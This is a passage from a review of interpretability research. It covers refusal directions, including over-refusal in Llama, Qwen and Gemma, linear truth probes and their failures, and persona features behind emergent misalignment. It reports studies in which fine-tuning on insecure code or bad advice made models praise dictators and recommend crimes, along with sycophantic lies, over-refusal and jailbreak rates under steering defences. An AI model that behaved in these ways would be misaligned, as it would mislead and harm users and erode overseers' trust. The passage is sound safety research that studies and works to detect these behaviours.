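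Maskey and colleagues then repeated the geometric analysis on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, with 12 tasks. In each model, they measured how much of the set of task directions a single best direction could capture. A share of 100% would mean that all the task directions pointed the same way.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
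| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, one direction summarises the refusal of harmful requests about equally well, a result Maskey and colleagues describe as close to model-invariant. Their result for mistaken refusal is decisive only in Llama. The gap between the two kinds of refusal has the same sign in Qwen and Gemma but is small. In Gemma, the average directions for correct and mistaken refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.90, against 0.67 in Llama, so a developer trying to fix over-refusal in Gemma would have a much smaller difference to work with.

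The large gap on Llama may also be partly noise. Of the 233 over-refusals in the 12-task set, 155 came from one task that involved picking out keywords, and several other tasks supplied fewer than 20 each. Averages over so few examples vary a lot in a space of thousands of dimensions, which would make the task directions look more different than they are. The results for Qwen and Gemma also cover only geometry, so the small gaps there were not tested by intervening on the models and observing their behaviour.

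### Not knowing and not being willing

Models also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer. *There Is More to Refusal* includes related categories, but its prompts come from several datasets with different topics and wording, which could explain some of the differences between its directions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by using 213 sets of four matched prompts.

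Each set contains four requests with the same topic and form, such as asking how to find someone's phone number. One names a target that does not exist, so the model cannot know the answer, and another names a real but sensitive target. Each of these has a control that names a target the model can properly answer about. Subtracting each control from its counterpart largely cancels out the topic, leaving one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal.

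The researchers used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a copy of each that they had trained further to make both kinds of refusal. In the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. It was 0.71 in Gemma-2-9B, the model in which the 11 categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Matching the prompts may have raised the figure, as may reporting the best layer.

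Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, which lies along the line midway between the two directions, and a remainder. The shared part was 0.92–0.95 of each direction's length. These values look stronger than the cosine similarities but follow from them, because two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s always have a shared part of length √((1 + s)/2). Even for perpendicular vectors, that length is 0.71.

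Their probes trained to recognise safety-based refusals also recognised knowledge-based ones with 80–86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge-based refusals reached only 58–63% on safety-based ones, where guessing gives 50%. The gap was 22–27 percentage points in every model, and it persisted in two more recent ones. Someone who ran only one of these transfer tests could conclude either that the mechanisms were largely the same or that they were nearly unrelated, depending on which test they ran.

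A possible reason is that the shared direction was strongest between a quarter and half of the way through the network, while the signals that distinguish the two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last few layers. In those last layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then selects the grounds. It resembles the shared core and specialised tail found with the SAEs.

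Although the angles were similar across the models, adding either direction made refusals much more common in the further-trained Llama, moderately more common in Qwen and only slightly more common in Gemma. The choice of prompts may have made the models look more alike. Son and colleagues started with 384 pairs and kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which excluded the prompts on which the models disagreed.

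### Refusal without attention

All the models above pass information between tokens by attention, so refusal directions could be a by-product of attention that models with other designs lack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* covers three such designs: Falcon-Mamba, which uses Mamba's state-space design; RWKV-6, which uses another form of recurrence; and Zamba2, a hybrid with both Mamba and attention layers. It compares them with two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

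The representation of harmfulness did recur in Falcon-Mamba, where a linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. The prompts were matched so closely in form that a probe using only surface features scored 0.54. The researchers then transferred a probe from each transformer to Falcon-Mamba using only a rotation. On the hardest category of prompts, which they had held out, the transferred probes averaged 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.33, so the transfer depended on the two models representing the same prompt in corresponding ways.

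Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer in these models adds its output. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that steering directions work better when researchers estimate them from a layer's own output, before it joins that total. This output comes from the attention component in a transformer, the state-space block in Falcon-Mamba, and the component that mixes information across tokens in RWKV-6. The place where a direction is applied apparently doesn't matter, since adding one fixed direction at the same strength in either place had statistically indistinguishable effects.

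Harmfulness was also easy to read (AUROC 0.95) from Falcon-Mamba's step size, an internal quantity that sets how much each token changes the running state. Holding the step size constant left refusal unchanged, so differences in step size were not what caused the model to refuse.

To test whether the directions cause refusal, the researchers used them to strengthen refusal whenever a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. The success rate of one common type of jailbreak fell from 98% to 5% in Falcon-Mamba and from 98% to 14% in Mistral. In RWKV-6, tested on 40 prompts, it fell only from 47.5% to 27.5%. This defence worked no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector flagged a prompt, so the result is useful mainly as evidence that the directions control refusal in each model design.

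The advice to avoid the residual stream is harder to reconcile with the transformer results. Arditi and colleagues found working directions there in 13 models, and working directions also appeared there in the study of the 11 categories. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that a direction from the residual stream can work at a narrow range of low strengths but produces broken text above that range. Both results can hold if the residual stream contains a usable direction that requires more careful selection and tuning, which the 2024 recipe provided.

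The causal evidence also varies across the new designs and is clearest for Falcon-Mamba and the Mamba layers of Zamba2. In RWKV-6, the direction carried over from Llama beat a random direction by a narrower margin because the random direction also had a sizeable effect. At Zamba2's attention layers, the difference was not decisive. Repeating the Falcon-Mamba experiments on a second, independently trained state-space model gave the same pattern. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each have only one safety-trained release, so it is not yet clear whether their weaker results come from the architecture or the particular model.

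## Truth probes trained afresh in many models

Factual truth, unlike refusal, does not depend on a developer's choices in post-training, so it is a good candidate for a concept with the same linear form in all large models, if any such concept exists. A reliable truth probe would also be useful, because a model sometimes outputs a false statement even though its activations distinguish that statement from the correct answer.

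Researchers use "truth" for two labels. Some train probes on statements that the model reads, such as "The city of Paris is in France", marked true or false. Others train them on the model's own answers to questions, marked correct or incorrect. A result for one label may not hold for the other.

### The early probes and how they failed

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell assembled true and false statements on several subjects and trained a small neural network to tell them apart from a model's activations. The network also worked on a subject left out of its training. That year Marks and Tegmark presented evidence that a linear probe is enough for this task. They used the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements and found that this direction carried over to new topics and sentence structures. They also reported that the direction had a strong causal effect, based on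 interventions.

Burns and colleagues had already found a truth direction in 2022 without using any labels. Their method relies on logic. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so a probe for truth should give the two halves of such a pair opposite answers. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities the probe assigns to the two halves, training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to both. A confident, consistent pair (0.9 and 0.1) has a loss of 0.01, an uncertain pair (0.5 and 0.5) has a loss of 0.25, and a contradictory pair (0.9 and 0.9) has a loss of 1.45.

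However, a probe can have zero loss under this formula without tracking truth. For example, it could output 1 for every statement without the word "not" and 0 for every statement with it. Researchers can remove that solution by centring the activations for statements and their negations separately, but others remain. Suppose each prompt also quotes someone who thinks Paris is in Spain. "Paris is in Spain" agrees with that opinion and its negation disagrees, so a probe for agreement has zero loss too. Unsupervised training can find whichever of these features is most prominent in the activations. Finding a low-loss direction in a second model is therefore weak evidence that it is the same direction, or that either one represents truth.

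The problem for supervised probes was negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, adding negation to the statements reduced the probes' accuracy by roughly 20%, according to the survey of earlier work in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). A probe that had learned truth should also classify negated statements such as "Paris is not in Australia" correctly.

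### Two directions instead of one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that probes trained on affirmative statements mix two directions. True statements lie at the same end of the general truth direction, t_G, whether or not they contain a negation. True affirmative statements and true negated statements lie at opposite ends of the polarity direction, t_P.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the same idea to Qwen2.5-1.5B and gives a simple recipe. Each fact appears in four forms, affirmative or negated and true or false, and the directions come from the four averages:

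t_A = mean(affirmative true) − mean(affirmative false)

t_N = mean(negated true) − mean(negated false)

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a direction close to t_A, which mixes the general truth direction, t_G, with the polarity direction. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets the probe learn a direction closer to t_G.

To test whether two directions were enough, Bürger and colleagues removed both from the training activations and looked for any remaining truth signal. They found some that was tied to individual topics, but it was a minor part of the total. They concluded that the two directions capture most of the linear representation of truth, though they said that other kinds of statement might reveal more.

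### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that truth probes fail on negated statements because weaker models don't represent truth consistently. The usual explanation, which Levinstein and Herrmann had given, is that the probing method is at fault. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, and then tested each probe on the negated versions of the same statements. They did this in eight models, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

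The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They passed on four topics in both versions of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in the 70-billion-parameter base model, and on all six in its chat version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four types of probe performed almost identically, although one was a multi-layer network and another only a difference in means. This supports the view that the choice of model matters more than the type of probe. Mistral-7B, the only non-Llama model compared, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B.

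Bao and colleagues also checked that a probe can't create a truth direction by itself. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the four probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model.

However, Bao and colleagues used a low threshold for success, counting any topic with an AUROC above 0.5. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both passed, while 0.49 and 0 both failed. A score of 0.49 is close to chance, but a probe with an AUROC of 0 separates the classes perfectly and only has them the wrong way round. Bao and colleagues also tested each model at a single layer, the one where the gap between true and false statements was largest relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B this measure had a clear peak only for the Spanish vocabulary, so the failures in that model could come from a poor choice of layer.

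### How a near-perfect probe gets everything backwards

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a new probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, but those from the middle layers did well.

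A toy model with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is the general truth direction and the second is the polarity direction. In an early layer, the general signal has strength 1 and the polarity signal has strength 4. In a later layer, the strengths are reversed. The probe in each layer is half the difference in means between the two affirmative statements, so it is (1, 4) in the early layer and (4, 1) in the later one.

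| Statement | Early activation | Early score | Later activation | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 4) | 17 | (4, 1) | 17 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −4) | −17 | (−4, −1) | −17 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −4) | −15 | (4, −1) | 15 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 4) | 15 | (−4, 1) | −15 |

Both probes rank the true affirmative statement above the false one, so the affirmative statements reveal no problem. On the negated statements, the early probe gives the true statement a score of −15 and the false one a score of 15. It ranks the only true–false pair in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.

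If g and p are the strengths of the general and polarity signals, a true negated statement scores g² − p² and a false one scores p² − g². The AUROC on negated statements is therefore 0 when p is larger than g, 0.5 when they are equal, and 1 when g is larger. Real activations are noisy, so the change is more gradual. The polarity signal may well be something simple, such as whether the city and the country match, as "Paris" and "France" do in both a true affirmative statement and a false negated one.

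At layer 7 the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

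In the Llama ladder, Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, close to the point where the two signals are equally strong. There, a small difference between topics could decide whether the AUROC falls above or below 0.5. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from how far each was through this transition at the layer chosen for it.

Poulis and colleagues also provide some evidence against the claim that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. In the later layers of all four of their models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, probes transferred well between affirmative, negated and paired statements. But Poulis and colleagues didn't test Llama 2, and all these statements were about which country a city is in, so general capability may still matter for other topics.

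### Whether different tasks share a direction

Azizian and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one task to predict if a model's answer is correct also works on other tasks. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets in Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, probes trained on any of three general-knowledge datasets worked on the other two, but probes trained on biology questions or mathematics problems transferred poorly. Results were similar in the other two models.

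Azizian and colleagues then tried training on the other six tasks together, looking for a weighted combination of the other six probes, and building a more complex classifier with 16 small networks. None of these matched a probe trained on the target task. They wanted to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task, but ordinary probes with their default threshold accepted 34% on average. Setting the threshold more cautiously cut this to 9%, but then the probes accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

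Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar split with a simpler method. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation on the wrong answer options from the activation on the right one, then averaged the 50 differences. They did this in five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, choosing the option that scored highest along this direction was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option the model rated most probable.

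In the three smallest models, they also tried the science direction on other tasks. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it added only 5 to 13 points, whereas a direction fitted to TruthfulQA itself added 38 to 45. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the science direction *lowered* accuracy by 11 to 27 points. (Some of the large gain from TruthfulQA's own direction may come from the way its correct answers are worded rather than from their truth.)

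*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The activations therefore contain the information, as they do for negated statements in the early layers, but the direction learned on TruthfulQA ranks HaluEval's answers partly backwards.

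### Why small cosines are weak evidence

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the directions of their probes, which they describe as largely orthogonal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues found no pair of tasks with a similarity above 0.31 in any model, or above 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B.

"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these figures. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and two random vectors in that space typically have a cosine of around 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.5 is a substantial overlap. Noise can also make directions look more different than they are. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction and the high-school biology direction had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction improved accuracy on biology by 20 points and the biology direction did not improve it at all. Armstrong and colleagues had only 10 to 30 examples per subject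 to estimate each direction from, so the small cosine probably reflects a poor estimate of the biology direction more than a separate notion of correctness.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied probes for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on definitions classified empirical claims with an AUROC of 0.99, even though the cosine similarity between probes was near zero for most pairs of domains.

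Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, but activations vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. Two probes can disagree completely about the directions that hardly vary and still give almost the same scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

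For example, the probes (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which suggests that they are nearly opposed. If the data has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92, so the probes rank the data in almost the same order.

The weighted cosine predicted how well probes transferred between domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is already nearly perfect, so a probe that agrees with it will usually be accurate too. Still, the result shows that a small ordinary cosine isn't enough to establish that two tasks have separate truth directions. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong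 and colleagues measured are better evidence of separate directions, because they don't depend on the choice of geometry.

### One probe for everything

Ying and colleagues also found that some probes failed to transfer. They built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In a second dataset, a prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement breaks the instruction. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these two datasets. The probe trained on the dishonest-person data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths.

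When they trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. This is compatible with the failures Azizian and colleagues reported, because the mixtures that failed were tested on tasks missing from their training data, while the joint probe had seen examples of every domain on which it was tested. When Azizian and colleagues included all seven tasks in training, their probe fell only slightly short of the specialised ones. Both results are consistent with the idea that a single linear probe can cover every task it was trained on but may fail on a new kind.

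*The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar result for some models. Training probes on several datasets at once improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested, by 24 to 42 points on a science dataset in the Qwen, Mistral and Llama examples. In the older, smaller GPT-2 base models, the gain was at most about 5 points.

Ying and colleagues interpret their results as a spectrum, with both general directions and directions specific to one domain. After removing the general directions from the activations, they still found others that worked well in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. It is less clear that the model uses the general direction as a concept. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along both types of direction and measured how much more probable the correct answer to a factual question became relative to a wrong one. On a logarithmic scale, the domain-specific directions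 raised this relative probability slightly, by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for control.

These effects are small, and other causal evidence is also weak. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), removing the part of the activations that encoded correctness changed only 1.5% of the models' predictions. Marks and Tegmark found a strong causal effect for simple factual statements, but it may not extend to the correctness of answers in general.

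### What a researcher can expect in a new model

Researchers have again found true and false statements about simple facts to be linearly separable in every recent model family they have tried, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a truth axis found without training a classifier reached 0.94 on held-out pairs of statements, and a full linear probe reached 0.99. The gap suggests that a single axis leaves out some of the information, even for one task in one small model.

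Probes separate true from false statements less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", using lists of different lengths. The probes were almost perfect with two cities, but their AUROC fell to about 0.82 with five, and most of that drop had already occurred at three. Statements with two or three arithmetic operations were harder still. Generalisation to the longer lists was low in all four models, so this limit replicated, as did the success on simple facts. However, the researchers did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so the probes may have done worse only because the models could not do the harder tasks.

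The direction can also change with the prompt. Probes trained with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement were almost at right angles to those trained without it, at least for simple facts. Most of this shift disappeared when the researchers removed the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt, so it seems to have depended on the model being about to respond as well as on the instruction.

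A researcher who trains a truth probe on a new model should therefore expect it to work on simple statements like those in its training set. To count as a general truth detector, the probe would also have to work on negated statements, at several layers, and on the task and prompt format in which it will be used. Until it passes those tests, a high AUROC on the original dataset shows only that the model separates the statements in that dataset.

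## Persona and misalignment features in open-weight model families

A little more training can undo the character that developers give a model in post-training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Other groups soon reproduced the behaviour in open-weight models, including some with only half a billion parameters, but the explanation for it has been harder to reproduce.

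### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for that explanation inside GPT-4o, whose internals they could study because they worked at OpenAI. They first showed that fine-tuning the model on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance made it more misaligned than fine-tuning it on insecure code did. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way.

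They then trained an SAE on the activations that pre-training text produced in GPT-4o's middle layer, with a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They ran 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers through the model before and after fine-tuning, and computed for each feature

Δ = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before fine-tuning

They averaged Δ over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of its answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Finally, they read the texts on which those ten were most active.

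The strongest feature responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature ranked only tenth by Δ, and one of the final ten ranked 573rd, so the before-and-after comparison narrowed the search, but identifying the features that mattered required steering.

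Adding the toxic persona feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour. The change in the feature's activation also separated the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones without error. The activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% misaligned on the usual evaluation. However, steering with the feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts without increasing factual errors, and the models trained on insecure code had a different pattern of active features from those trained on bad advice.

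Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from pre-training text, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones because they make those answers more likely. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misbehaviour spreads.

Outside researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and grade its answers, but they had no access to its weights or activations. They could therefore check whether the behaviour occurred, but not whether a feature controlled it. They also could not use the feature's vector in another model, because the vector is defined in GPT-4o's activation space. To test the explanation, they had to run the same procedure on models with public weights.

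### The same procedure in four open models

Arditi and Chen trained SAEs on a Llama and a Qwen model in 2025 and reported similar features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used those SAEs and added two Gemma models, for which public SAEs already existed. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers from the same field. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the original model, removes changes caused by the subject matter alone.

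Most of the 200 features that rose most in each field had nothing obvious to do with alignment. The alignment-related features that changed belonged to the same categories in all four models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant fell. Vetter and colleagues picked 25 to 39 candidates per model from short descriptions of what each feature responds to, then steered with them. They tested 8 open-ended questions with 30 answers each and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. The steering column gives the best result with at most 10% of answers incoherent, and the last column gives the range across the three fields.

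| Model | Features tried | Features that induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rates after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The 62% comes from one feature in Gemma 3. It responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself, and Vetter and colleagues consider it similar to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. In the other three models, the most effective feature represented prescriptive views about gender (Gemma 2), propagandistic praise (Llama) and a Machiavellian strategist (Qwen). Single features already present in a model could therefore make it misaligned in three families, but the most powerful one was clearly a toxic character only in Gemma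 3.

It is unclear why steering worked so much better in the Gemma models. The two Gemma SAEs come from a different project than the Llama and Qwen SAEs, and Vetter and colleagues examined only two or three layers of each model. Qwen could have a strong feature in a layer they did not examine, or one that is missing from its SAE's dictionary.

The agreement on categories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers searched for descriptions like those reported in earlier work. Two other results are more persuasive. Three of the four effective Llama features, and one of the Qwen features, were ones that Arditi and Chen had already found by a different selection method. And when Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features drawn at random from the most-changed ones, the average misalignment rate was at most 0.2% in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for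 the hand-picked features. (The hand-picked averages are low because about four in five of those features did nothing either.)

Steering could also reduce misalignment. In Llama trained on harmful medical data, strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's description of its own role cut the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. But the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can produce a behaviour is not necessarily the one through which fine-tuning produced it.

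### What pre-training text did and did not induce

If these features come from pre-training, the text that produced them might induce misalignment by itself. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from an open corpus by how strongly they activated each of 23 effective features. The highest-ranked documents were often about villains, domination or coercive control, while those for the sarcasm features were mocking prose on almost any subject.

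Fine-tuning on the documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not produce clean misalignment. For three of the features, the researchers turned the documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3 reached 10.4% misalignment with under 10% incoherence. Pairs based on Gemma 3's feature also produced 10.8% misalignment in Gemma 2.

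Part of this effect comes from the format, since new pairs inspired by random documents gave Gemma 3 a rate of 4.0%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from that of machine-written phrasing. Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent. The finding that human-written text does not induce the behaviour is therefore one of the better-replicated ones here, although nobody has yet tested human-written examples that match the synthetic ones in form.

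### Directions that converge

Some researchers look for a misaligned persona without an SAE. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they compute by prompting a model to show a trait such as evil, prompting it again to show the opposite, and taking the difference between the two sets of activations. They used these vectors to monitor and steer traits including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and to detect persona changes caused by fine-tuning.

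In the same year, Turner and colleagues made emergent misalignment easier to study by publishing model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, changing only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

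Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned fine-tuned model and subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean on misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and ablating it from several other misaligned models made them less misaligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. These models were all fine-tuned from the same parent, so the similarity does not show that a direction would work in another model family.

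#### Whether the direction was there beforehand

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether fine-tuning creates this structure or uses one the model already has. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised the differences for each of four fields, including code and sports, as a four-dimensional subspace.

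The four persona subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 0.0008. Subspaces for formal or casual writing style overlapped even more across fields, at 0.80. But the part shared by the persona subspaces lay mostly outside the part shared by the style subspaces, so style alone does not explain the persona overlap.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, Nadaf reports that removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The removal may therefore have prevented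 the model from learning any kind of bad character, rather than blocking a specific route from bad advice to broader misalignment. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment.

"Pre-existing" here means present before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been post-trained, so the experiment cannot show that the structure dates from pre-training.

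Nadaf also compared Turner's three organisms and found that fine-tuning had moved their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. This is an independent check of the convergence claim, though in one model. In GPT-4o, framing the insecure code as educational had removed most of the misalignment, but Nadaf did not reproduce this in the same Qwen model. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the code was framed as educational.

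Evidence from models of other sizes is mixed. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who removed a persona direction during fine-tuning in models of two other sizes and saw misalignment fall in both. When they instead steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the optimiser compensated for the steering. The two interventions sound similar, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the direction can be used to prevent misalignment.

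### The case against a general misalignment direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one direction for misalignment. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice, so Li and colleagues also compared directions from models trained on other kinds of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, close to the earlier results, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. They also rewrote the bad medical advice as code without changing its content, and in Qwen2.5-32B the directions from the two versions had a similarity of 0.46.

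The difference affected behaviour too. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The comparison did not include a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction and how much any similar disturbance would cause. Either way, a developer who ablated the insecure-code direction as a general remedy would have made this model worse.

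Nadaf's similarity of 0.90 does not resolve this objection, because all three model organisms were trained on advice. A common component is still possible. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature rose after training on either code or advice, even though the overall pattern of features differed. A difference in means reflects everything that distinguishes two sets of answers, including format, so any shared component could be a small part of it. Nobody has yet removed the format-specific part and compared what remains across code and advice.

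Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Using the model before harmful fine-tuning, they measured the distance between its activation on each test prompt and its average activation on the training prompts. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. This held in Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models, which makes it a stronger replication across families than most of the work on directions.

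They also argue that the fine-tuned model has not simply become an evil character. If it had, its evilness should be as unrelated to distance as that of a model prompted to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with −0.08 when the original models were prompted to be evil. But the correlations with the evil prompt ranged from +0.69 in Gemma to −0.66 in Olmo, where fine-tuning gave almost the same value, −0.65.

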